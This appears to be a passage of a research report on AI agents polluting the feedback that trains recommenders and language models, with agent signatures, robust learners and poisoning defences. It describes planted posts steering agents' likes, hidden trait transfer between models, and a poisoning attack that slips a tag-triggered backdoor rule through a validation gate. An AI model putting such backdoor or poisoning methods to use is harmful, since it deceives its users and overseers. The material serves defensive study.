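| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 pro | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16.2% |

The same user could therefore look about four times as enthusiastic with a Qwen agent as with a Llama agent. Part of the gap may come from differences in the posts the agents saw, because each agent's earlier likes affected what it saw next. But a learner that simply counts likes would still give the owners of Qwen agents more influence than the owners of Llama agents. If a company switched its agent from GPT-5.4 to the cheaper GPT-5.4-nano, its customers' accounts might suddenly like twice as many posts, even though the customers' tastes hadn't changed.

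### Posts that steer an agent's likes

The main aim of the *Like Trap* experiment was to find out whether planted posts could take over an agent's feed. The simulated recommender gave each post the score

match with the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to recent likes),

where the recent likes were normally the last five. Suppose an ordinary post has a profile match of 0.8 and a similarity to recent likes of 0.6. Its score is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. A planted post with a weaker profile match of 0.7 but a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33, so it ranks higher.

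Xing and colleagues added 200 planted posts to 2,000 ordinary ones. The planted posts formed five groups, each a worse match for the user's profile than the one before. Likes for each group raised the scores of the next. The worst-matched group first filled half the feed after about 180 to 250 rounds on average, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 planted posts became candidates for the feed even though their profile match alone was too low to qualify, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of those. An agent running on OpenClaw, which people use to manage real accounts, also ended up with a feed full of planted posts.

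Hostile feedback can therefore reach a learner through honest customers' accounts. The person who plants the posts doesn't need fake accounts or stolen passwords, because other people's agents supply the likes. A search for Sybil accounts would miss this attack.

The experiment doesn't show that agents are easier to steer than their owners, because the attacker knew the user's profile and no people browsed the same feed for comparison. The recommender also used a fixed formula instead of training on the likes, and five likes for other posts would have cleared the planted ones from its memory. A model trained on those likes might keep their effect for longer, but Xing and colleagues didn't test one.

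### When agents outvote people

Suppose a shop's recommender learns which of two products customers prefer. People choose A 60% of the time, and agents choose it 20% of the time. If agents supply a share *a* of the events, A's overall share is

0.6(1 − a) + 0.2a = 0.6 − 0.4a.

This falls below half once *a* exceeds 25%. The recommender then ranks B first for everyone, although most people still prefer A.

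| Agents' share of events | A's share of choices |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% |

These preferences are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If people chose A only 52% of the time, agents would reverse the ranking by supplying just over 6% of events. If an agent's session produces ten times as many events as a person's, about 3% of sessions can supply 25% of events.

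Owners' instructions reduce the effect of the agents' own preferences. Suppose half of the agents' choices follow instructions that name the product, and these owners prefer A as often as everyone else. The agents then choose A 40% of the time on average, and the ranking changes only if agents supply more than half of the events.

A personalised recommender can go wrong for one person well before agents make up much of a site's traffic. Agents may produce less than 1% of the site's events but 80% of the events on Maria's account. Her recommendations would then mostly reflect her agent's behaviour.

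Allouah, Laurito and Xing, each working with colleagues, measured what agents choose. None of them trained a live recommender on those choices, so their studies don't show how much such training would change one.

### Agents built on the learner's own model

A language model that trains on agents' text may also pick up the agents' traits, even from text that doesn't refer to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student" model on the remaining numbers. The student also came to favour owls, and harmful tendencies could spread in the same way.

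The effect generally disappeared unless the teacher and student had the same base model or very closely matched ones.

A much simplified example shows why. Suppose one internal setting affects both the numbers a model writes and how strongly it favors owls. Training the teacher to favor owls raises the setting from 1 to 1.2, which also slightly changes its numbers. A student that starts at 1 and learns to copy those numbers will move its setting towards 1.2, and so will favor owls more. In a model with a different internal arrangement, the settings that control the numbers may not affect how strongly it favors owls.

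The same reasoning works with many settings. Let *d* be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix *J* describe how a model's outputs respond to changes in its settings. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce its squared error in copying the teacher, its settings change by approximately ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

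d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. To this approximation, the student either moves in the teacher's direction or makes no progress along it, whatever the text is about.

If a chatbot learns from conversations and some of its users are agents built on the same model, it could pick up traits that came from the agents' extra training. For example, a company's shopping agent might ask the company's own chatbot for advice, and the chatbot might then train on what the agent wrote. A filter for harmful content might not help, because the text can look entirely ordinary. The company would have to filter by origin instead, which should be easier for its own agents because it runs the model and can record what they send.

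A video recommender doesn't share a base model with the agents that use it, so this effect shouldn't apply. The outcome is less clear when a language model learns only from reactions. Cursor's Tab, for example, learns from whether users accept its suggestions, and each acceptance or rejection carries far less information than a page of text. Cloud and colleagues trained their student models directly on the teacher's output in controlled experiments, not on a live product's mixture of human and agent traffic.

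### How an agent can sign its requests

To treat agents differently, a developer has to know which events came from them. Behavioural detectors can only estimate this. Web Bot Auth lets an agent declare itself in a way that others can't easily forge. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address.
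2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign part of each request. It adds the signature, a list of what it signed and the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.

A program with a fake User-Agent header can't produce a valid signature for ChatGPT's published key without the private key. The signature also stays valid if the agent's IP address changes.

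Web Bot Auth is still a draft in a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, published the current version on September 1, 2026. It expires on March 5, 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

Some large companies already use the method. Lee announced in *The age of agents* (August 2025) that Cloudflare would give "signed agents" their own traffic category, separate from crawlers. These agents mainly follow instructions from end users, and their browser platform signs their requests. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The category helps a training filter separate agents acting for a person from bots that collect data for a company.

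*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven agents published stable names and IP ranges that a website could check, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers at home or local addresses. For 21 of the 30, the survey found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was AI.

Google has since begun testing signatures. It added an agent called Google-Agent to its documentation in March 2026 and instructions for checking signatures in May, according to its *Changelog*. But Google signs only some of this agent's requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises websites to keep checking IP addresses and using other methods as well.

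Google also suggests that a website that needs to respond quickly can answer a request first and check its signature afterwards. This suits a training filter, which doesn't need the result immediately, but the website has to save the result with the event. If it records only "Maria bought brand B", the developer can't later tell that an agent placed the order.

### What a signature leaves unproven

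A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular address signed part of the request. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is honest or whether anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major leave delegation and the identity of human users outside the protocol. They also advise against tying keys to individual people, because websites could then track them. Requests from Maria's agent and a vote-rigger's agent could therefore carry the same company's signature.

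The signature may not cover the feedback. The draft requires an agent to sign the name of the website or the full address of the page. The signature covers the body of the request, which often contains the rating, only if the agent adds a digest (a short code computed from the body), and the draft doesn't require one. A website can ask for a more complete signature, and a developer who plans to rely on signed ratings should do so. Otherwise, somebody who obtained a signed request could reuse the signature with a different rating until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours.

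Signatures can help a developer label some agent events, but a missing signature doesn't show whether an event came from a person or a bot. Most requests from both people and bots are unsigned, and a hostile operator has little reason to sign.

If the address that holds an operator's public key goes offline, websites without a saved copy can't verify any of that operator's requests. A filter that treats every unverified event as human would then add all of those requests to the human data. When a website can't check a request, Meunier and Major recommend recording it as unverified, separately from requests with valid or invalid signatures.

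Other proposals would add information about the owner. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests headers that name the agent, the user it represents and its intent, along with a token that links the agent to the user's existing login. Akamai, which sells bot management, describes two payment-related schemes that can pass on the user's identity, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and KYAPay. Akamai expects adoption to take time.

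Even a perfect delegation token would prove only that Maria sent the agent shopping. To know whether she chose brand B, the shop would need to see her instructions, which she may prefer to keep private.

### Proof of a person and proof of a model

*Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a different approach, in which a trusted issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one digital credential. The holder can use it to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. The holder has a different pseudonym at each website, so websites can't track them by combining records. World ID, an existing system with a similar aim, issues a credential after a device scans a person's eyes.

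A personhood credential could limit each person to one account, which would make Sybil accounts much harder to create. But it doesn't prove that the person made a particular click, because Maria could let her agent use her account, and somebody else could sell or lend their credential. Adler and colleagues suggest using such credentials to show that an AI assistant acts for a real person. A learner could then count Maria and her agent as one person, but the credential wouldn't show which of them chose the coffee.

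Proof-of-Agentness, which Xu and Li proposed in 2026, tests whether a language model took part. It is for services that welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts. In one version, a program fills a story template with random names and facts, then asks a question about them. The program can compute the answer from the facts it inserted, but the visitor has to work it out from about 820 words of text.

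Xu and Li gave 100 such questions to each of eight language models, which answered 772 of the 800 correctly (96.5%). Each answer took 1,647 tokens on average. Two simple scripts got 21% and 4% right. If a website allowed three independent attempts, the better script would pass about half the time, since 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51. Xu and Li suggest removing questions that simple scripts can answer. They didn't test more sophisticated programs without a language model, so the true gap between language models and other programs may be smaller.

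Xu and Li acknowledge that, as with a CAPTCHA, a client can pass and then let a script do the rest. If one pass lets the client submit 100 ratings, the average is only about 16 tokens per rating. A vote-rigger's agent can also pass as easily as Maria's.

The table compares what each method could tell a learner.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | The holder of a published key signed part of the request | Whose agent it is, and who made the choice |
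| Personhood credential | A real person obtained the credential | Whether that person or a program is acting |
| Proof-of-Agentness challenge | A language model probably helped to answer | Whom the agent serves, and what acts afterwards |

Xu and Li also propose an overall score for how likely a visitor is to be an agent. A visitor gets the maximum score for either a verified signature or a passed challenge. That may be reasonable for deciding whether to admit a visitor, but they point out that a script can use an authenticated agent identity. A developer who wants to know whether a language model made a choice should record the signature and the challenge result separately.

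### Exclude, separate or include

Excluding agents makes the most sense when a learner is supposed to reflect human taste. On a video app, for example, an agent's like is weak evidence of what people enjoy watching. Exclusion also protects the learner from agents' position preferences, steered likes and subliminal learning. Maria still gets her coffee, so she loses nothing that day.

Excluding an agent's actions from the training data may disadvantage the person it acts for later, because her wishes no longer influence the model. If people who find websites hard to use come to rely on agents, exclusion could remove much of what a shop knows about them. And if a developer excludes only agents that sign their requests, this removes honest agents from the data but leaves hostile ones in.

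The case for training on agents' actions is strongest for purchases. A shop has to stock what customers buy, whether a person or an agent chooses it. If agents place 30% of coffee orders and usually choose brand B, a sales forecast that ignores them will be wrong. An order that follows an owner's explicit instructions is also better evidence of the owner's preference than a casual click. But forecasting what will sell is a different task from recommending products to a person, and using agents' purchases for both leads to the reversed ranking in the earlier example.

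Separating the two kinds of traffic avoids that conflict. The shop can use all orders to forecast sales, human choices to rank products for people, and agent choices to rank products for agents. In the example, people still see A first and agents see B first, however many agents there are. The shop can also still update Maria's profile using things she clearly decided, such as ordering brand B by name or returning it.

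Separating agents' events from people's requires labels, which will sometimes be wrong, especially when an agent works in its owner's browser. Some errors are tolerable. Suppose agents supply 30% of events, and the shop correctly labels 90% of those and never mislabels a person. Agents then supply 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 4%, of the events labeled human, and A's share falls only from 60% to about 58%. But if A's lead were smaller, or on an account where the agent does nearly everything, the same error rate could change what people see.

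Separation seems the best default for a shop because it keeps the sales data without treating an agent's habits as human taste. Exclusion is safer for ratings and for text that trains a language model, particularly text from agents built on that same model. The evidence for this is indirect because none of the experiments described here compared the three policies on a live learner. A shop could begin to gather the missing evidence by asking a sample of agents' owners, after a purchase, whether they had named the product and whether they would choose it again.

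## What can the learner do when the filter is unsure?

A developer can give doubtful events less weight, limit each account's influence, wait for more evidence and test each update before releasing it. These measures make it harder, but not impossible, to influence the model with fake feedback. They also make the model adapt more slowly to real users and learn less about unusual tastes.

### Weighting events by the chance that they are human

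Most detectors produce a score, which a developer can convert into a probability that an event came from a person. The training system can then multiply the event's effect on the model by that probability. *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020) describes GraphRfi, which applies this weighting to users rather than single events. It trains a fraud detector and a recommender together, and reduces a user's contribution to the recommender's training if the detector rates the user as probably not genuine.

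Suppose 7,000 events are certainly human and another 2,000 each have a 50% chance of being human. About 1,000 of those 2,000 would then be human.

| Treatment of doubtful events | Human events kept, by weight | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 8,000 | 11% |
| Half weight | 7,500 | 6% |
| Dropped | 7,000 | 0% |

Giving the doubtful group half weight keeps the people in it in the training data, which matters if many of them use a keyboard or a screen reader and would otherwise disappear from the data. It can't separate those people from the agents, though, because everyone in the group has the same score.

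Weighting fails when a learner takes an average and every event in it is equally suspicious. For example, an obscure film might have 50 five-star ratings, each with a 10% chance of coming from a human. The weighted average is still five stars, because the weights cancel out. The developer can prevent this by starting every film with, for example, 20 notional ratings of three stars. The 50 suspicious ratings then count as five, and the average is (5 × 5 + 20 × 3) ÷ 25 = 3.4 stars, compared with 4.4 if they had full weight. But an obscure film that real viewers love will also take longer to rise.

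An agent that the detector mistakes for a person is a harder problem. If the detector gives its events a 95% probability of being human, they keep almost all their influence. Even at 50%, an attacker can make up for the lower weight by sending twice as many events.

The probabilities also become wrong when the mix of traffic changes. Suppose 80% of sessions are human, and one session has a 90% chance of being human. The traffic mix alone gives odds of 4 to 1, and the session's odds are 9 to 1, so its own evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25. If people later make up half of all sessions, the same evidence gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A filter that still uses 90% will give too much weight to agents.

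A detector's training labels may also be wrong. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) treats the labels as a starting estimate and revises them while the detector and recommender train together. This could correct the labels of some bots that were mislabeled as people, but only if their ratings differ from real people's.

### Limiting what one account can do

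A cap on events per account doesn't depend on how the detector scores each event. In the earlier contamination example, 7,920 human sessions and 200 agent sessions remained after filtering. If each session belongs to a different account, and each person generates 10 events and each agent 100, agents generate 20,000 of the 99,200 events, or 20%. Capping each account at 10 events reduces the agents' share to 2,000 of 81,200, or 2.5%.

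To regain 20%, the operator needs about 2,000 undetected accounts instead of 200. If the filter catches 90% of the operator's accounts, the operator has to start with about 20,000, and a group that large is easier to find by comparing accounts.

Real people vary more than this. Suppose a tenth of them give 55 events each and the rest give five, so the average is still 10. The same cap then discards 45% of the human events, and agents supply 4.4% of what remains. A cap therefore reduces the influence of the most active users as well as bots.

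Instead of keeping only an account's first ten events, the developer can keep them all and give each one less weight. For an account with 100 events, each event would get a weight of 0.1. This preserves more of a busy person's tastes, and an operator can't get around the cap by sending the fake ratings first.

A daily cap lets influence build up, since 10 events a day is 300 in a month. It also does little against a narrow attack, which might need only 100 votes on one topic. A lifetime limit of one vote per topic would force the attacker to use 100 accounts, whether a person or a program casts the votes. But it would also stop a programmer from teaching a code editor the same preference more than once.

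Per-account caps can't separate an owner from a delegated agent. If Maria's agent produces 80% of her account's events, it also has 80% of the account's capped influence.

### Waiting before training

Security staff often identify a bot days after it first appears. Its events are easy to remove if the learner hasn't yet trained on them. For example, if staff find a fifth of the remaining missed agents each day, about 21% (0.8⁷) remain after a week. The 200 missed sessions fall to 42, and contamination falls from 2.5% to 0.5% if agent and human sessions produce equally many events.

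A week is too long for some products. A live stream will have ended by then, and Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current version of the model. ByteDance found that its advertising model predicted clicks much better with online training, so waiting would cost it money.

One compromise is to train a fast model on recent events and regularly replace it with a slower model trained only on older, cleaned data. Bots that staff find within the week can still influence the fast model, but their events never reach the slow one. The bots can affect the slow model indirectly, because the fast model determines what people see and therefore which genuine reactions the slow model trains on.

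### A learner that expects some fake feedback

A learner can also make its decisions less sensitive to the bots that remain. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies this for bandits, which are simple learners that repeatedly choose among options such as videos. In one example, a botnet keeps triggering an advertisement without clicking on it, so that a competitor's advertisement looks better.

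The total corruption, C, measures the size of an attack by adding up the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in each round. If a reward is 1 for a like and 0 otherwise, each fake response adds at most 1. A hundred undetected accounts with a lifetime cap of 10 responses each can therefore add at most 1,000.

Their starting point is a bandit that shows each option equally often and drops one permanently when its average is clearly worse than another's. A few fake responses near the start can make it drop the best option. The simplest remedy is to demand more evidence by widening the margin of error around each average to

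margin = √(ln(2KT ÷ δ) ÷ n) + C ÷ n,

where K is the number of options, T the total number of rounds, n the number of times the bandit has shown the option, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The last term allows for the possibility that all the fake responses affected this option. The bandit drops an option only when its average trails another's by more than the two margins combined.

Suppose people like video A 60% of the time and video B 40% of the time, the bandit will make a million recommendations, and δ is 5%. If the observed averages match these rates, it has to show each video this many times before dropping B:

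| Corruption the margin allows for | Times it shows each video |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,820 |
| 100 | 3,540 |
| 1,000 | 15,300 |

The bandit has this disadvantage even if nobody attacks, and the developer has to choose C in advance. Lykouris and colleagues' main algorithm avoids both problems by running several bandits, called layers, in parallel. Each layer gets about half as many responses as the one before, chosen at random. With a million rounds there are about 20 layers, and the tenth gets roughly one response in a thousand. If the attacker's total corruption is 1,000, this layer receives about 1 unit of it on average. Layers that get fewer responses take longer to decide but are more reliable, so when one drops an option, all the faster layers must drop it too.

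The attacker can still make the algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option, grow in proportion to the amount of corruption C. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that no bandit can avoid this if it learns as quickly as the standard ones when there is no attack. An ordinary UCB bandit does much worse, because an attacker can control it with far less corruption.

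The guarantee for the layered algorithm can be too loose to help. In the example with A and B, if C is 1,000 and the unspecified constant in the formula is 1, the limit on regret is about 3 million likes, but recommending B every time would lose only 200,000. The wider margin guarantees at most about 166,000 showings of B, which is more useful here. A developer who can limit C with account caps may do better with the wider margin, although that requires a reliable upper estimate of how many accounts the filter misses.

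Both methods assume that each video's true like rate stays fixed and that one average is enough for everyone. In *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) allow for different tastes. Their bandit groups users who seem to like similar things and learns from each group's combined feedback. It gives a response less weight when it knows little about that user's taste for that kind of item. It also estimates each user's tastes without these weights, and flags the user as corrupted if the result is too far from the group's estimate.

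In a simulation of a million rounds, 100 of 1,000 users gave reversed feedback during the first 20,000. After 200,000 rounds, long after the attack had ended, the detector's AUC was only 0.60, little better than guessing. The AUC reached 0.855 by the end. In similar simulated attacks on real datasets, the final AUC was 0.85 for film ratings, 0.84 for Amazon reviews and only 0.63 for Yelp reviews. Detection this slow is more useful for cleaning up old data than for stopping an attack.

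The method's guarantees also assume that all users are equally likely to arrive in each round, which is false if a bot sends ten times as many events as a person. They further assume that everyone in a group has identical tastes, so the detector might flag a real person whose tastes fall between two groups.

### Proving a limit on the harm

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm an attacker can do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate certificates for an attacker who watches the model after every update and adapts the next fake example. They assume that each example has the same chance of coming from the attacker and that fake examples stay within a known range.

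A running average shows why a limit can exist. Suppose the learner estimates the share of viewers who like a video, and each response z changes its estimate θ slightly:

new θ = (1 − η)θ + ηz,

where η is the size of the step. If 60% of real viewers like the video and 2% of responses are fake, an attacker who always sends a dislike lowers the expected long-run estimate to 0.98 × 60%, or 58.8%. Better timing can't lower it further, because the attacker controls only 2% of responses and can't send anything below zero.

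For more complicated learners, the researchers choose a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. The average harm can't exceed the largest possible value of

harm now + expected λ after the next update − λ now,

taken over every state of the model and every fake example the attacker could send. When these values are added up over a long run, the changes in λ cancel out except for the first and last terms, which leaves the average harm. Any λ gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives one that is too high to be useful.

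Bose and colleagues worked out the calculation for averages and linear classifiers and left deep networks for future research. They also used the certificates to choose a learner's settings, such as the step size, by balancing accuracy on clean data against the worst possible harm.

One experiment used HelpSteer, a public dataset of chatbot answers with human ratings. The researchers used an existing language model to turn each question and answer into a short list of numbers, then trained a linear model to predict the helpfulness and correctness ratings. Both the certificates and simulated attacks showed that badly chosen settings made the model vulnerable. That agreement is encouraging, but a commercial reward model is usually a large neural network, which these certificates don't cover.

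The fixed chance of an attack is also a serious restriction, because a narrow attack can dominate one topic with a tiny share of all feedback. A certificate for the whole stream could still allow a large change on that topic. The attackers in these experiments tried to make the model worse on ordinary data, so the results concern broad drift more than narrow changes.

### When genuine feedback teaches the wrong lesson

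Removing every bot wouldn't guarantee good training data, because people don't always know whether the model succeeded. In Kongsilp's customer-service tests, the simulated customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the model after it had booked or changed the wrong thing. About 80% of the conversations accepted for training were failures.

The larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of its test tasks before this training and 4% after 30 days. When the training system used the true outcomes, the model's overall score still fell to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, and it improved on those but got worse at retail and telecom. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance, but training on true outcomes clearly did better on airline tasks.

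Feedback helped more in shopping tasks, where the simulated users had a better view of the result, but early mistakes could still be hard to undo. Of 20 runs in which a separate model judged the users' reactions, seven trained on a failed attempt the first night. Six of those seven scored 3 or less out of 100 after two weeks. Of the other 13, only one scored below 28, and it never learned anything. A developer should therefore be especially strict about training examples when a model has few of them, since each bad one then has more influence.

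The four models that did well for two weeks under the stricter judge scored only 9 to 22 after 60 days, while models trained on true outcomes stayed near 62. The stricter judge accepted about two lessons a day, while a judge that knew the true outcomes accepted about 20. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline, and suggests testing this by limiting the judge that knows the true outcomes to two lessons a day.

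Letting a model judge its own work did not work as a substitute. In five runs of a year each, models that did this after being given the user's reaction peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5. Where a product has them, purchases, returns and code that stays in place may be better evidence than a user's thanks. Bots can fake some of these too, but faking a purchase costs more than faking a click.

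### Testing an update before release

A validation gate is a test that an update must pass before the developer adopts it. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on an AI agent that learns through edits to its written instructions. A program runs the agent on tasks, compares its results with reference answers and proposes edits. The program adopts the edited version only if the agent scores higher with it on a separate validation set. The attacker could contribute tasks and reference answers but couldn't edit the instructions directly.

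The aim was to plant a rule that made the agent reply with a fixed phrase whenever a question contained a particular tag. With 10 of 100 training examples poisoned, the program repeatedly wrote the rule into proposed instructions, but a clean validation set blocked it. The rule got through when 5%, 10% or 20% of the validation answers were also poisoned. At 10%, the new instructions scored 77%, including credit for all 10 poisoned answers, while the old ones scored 70%. Each figure comes from one run, so these results show that a poisoned validation set can let the rule through, but not how often it will.

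A gate that uses clean validation data can also miss poisoning. When the researchers poisoned 30% of 400 training examples, the rule passed a clean validation set in all three runs. The agent then gave the planted phrase on all 200 test questions with the tag and on none of the 200 without it. In the one run with a direct comparison, it answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, compared with 171 after training without poison, so a general test would have shown almost nothing wrong, as with the planted habits in *LLM Hypnosis*.

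The clean questions never contained the tag, so the rule couldn't lower the score. The program also accepted or rejected several edits together. In a follow-up test, a useful edit raised the validation score from 17% to about 37%, and adding the harmful rule hardly changed that score. Koh and colleagues call this the carrier effect because the useful edit carries the harmful one through the gate.

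They suggest testing each edit separately, though they haven't measured how well that works or what resources it requires. A change to a neural network's weights is harder to divide into separate edits. The developer could instead train one version with the doubtful events and one without, then compare them on the topics where those events were concentrated.

Random tests are unlikely to find a narrow change. If a topic comes up in one of every 10,000 questions, a random set of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including it. The developer can use the training log to find topics that suddenly received more feedback and test those directly.

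The attack didn't work everywhere. On spreadsheet tasks, the program tended to turn the attacker's text into general advice, and the exact rule didn't survive in any of the three runs. Reference answers also give an attacker more control than thumbs-up ratings do. But a company that uses live ratings to approve an update, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4o, has the same basic weakness as the poisoned gate.

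### Undoing an update

To remove the effects of bots found after training, a developer needs a log of which account produced each event, how much weight the event had, which model version the user saw and which update used the event. Logging the detector's score and version also helps, because a better detector can then recheck old events.

Simple counts are easy to correct. If a video has 200 likes from 500 showings, and banned accounts supplied 100 of those likes and 100 of those showings, subtracting their activity lowers the like rate from 40% to 25%. A neural network is harder to correct because each update starts from the result of the previous one. Developers usually restore a copy saved before the first bad event and train it again on the cleaned log. If the attack began nine days ago, they have to repeat nine days of training.

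Written instructions are easier to inspect and repair. When Koh and colleagues deleted the planted rule after one run, the agent stopped producing the phrase, and its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 174 out of 200. Later training might not have removed the rule, because in two of the three runs the program had put it in a protected section that its regular edits couldn't change.

Retraining can't recover reactions that the learner never collected. If an attack stopped a recommender from showing a video for a month, the recommender has no genuine reactions from that month to retrain on. It has to start showing the video again and learn from new viewers.

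### What real users lose

Caution slows adaptation for everyone, but people with unusual tastes may lose the most. Suppose 2% of viewers love a rare kind of music, and the filter gives their events half weight because few other accounts behave like theirs. Their share of the training data falls to about 1%. *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?* (2018) found that fake reviews affected some groups of real users more than others and that average measures hid the difference. It also warned against treating people with unpopular tastes as spammers.

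A system like GraphRfi could make this worse over time, because its fraud detector uses the recommender's predictions. People with unusual tastes are harder to predict, so they might look less genuine. The recommender would then learn less from them and predict their ratings even less accurately. A developer can check for this by comparing the average weight given to different groups of users, including people who like rare items.

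A trusted panel of people can provide clean data for the release test, but a panel of 500 would have only about 10 members from a group that makes up 2% of users, too few to represent that group's range of tastes. The developer also has to keep agents out after recruitment, since a verified member might later let an AI assistant answer for them. Those answers probably wouldn't help an attacker plant a particular rule, but they could favour updates that language models rate highly over updates that people like. Occasional in-person sessions would give the developer answers to compare with the panel's online ones, but they would make the panel smaller and slower.
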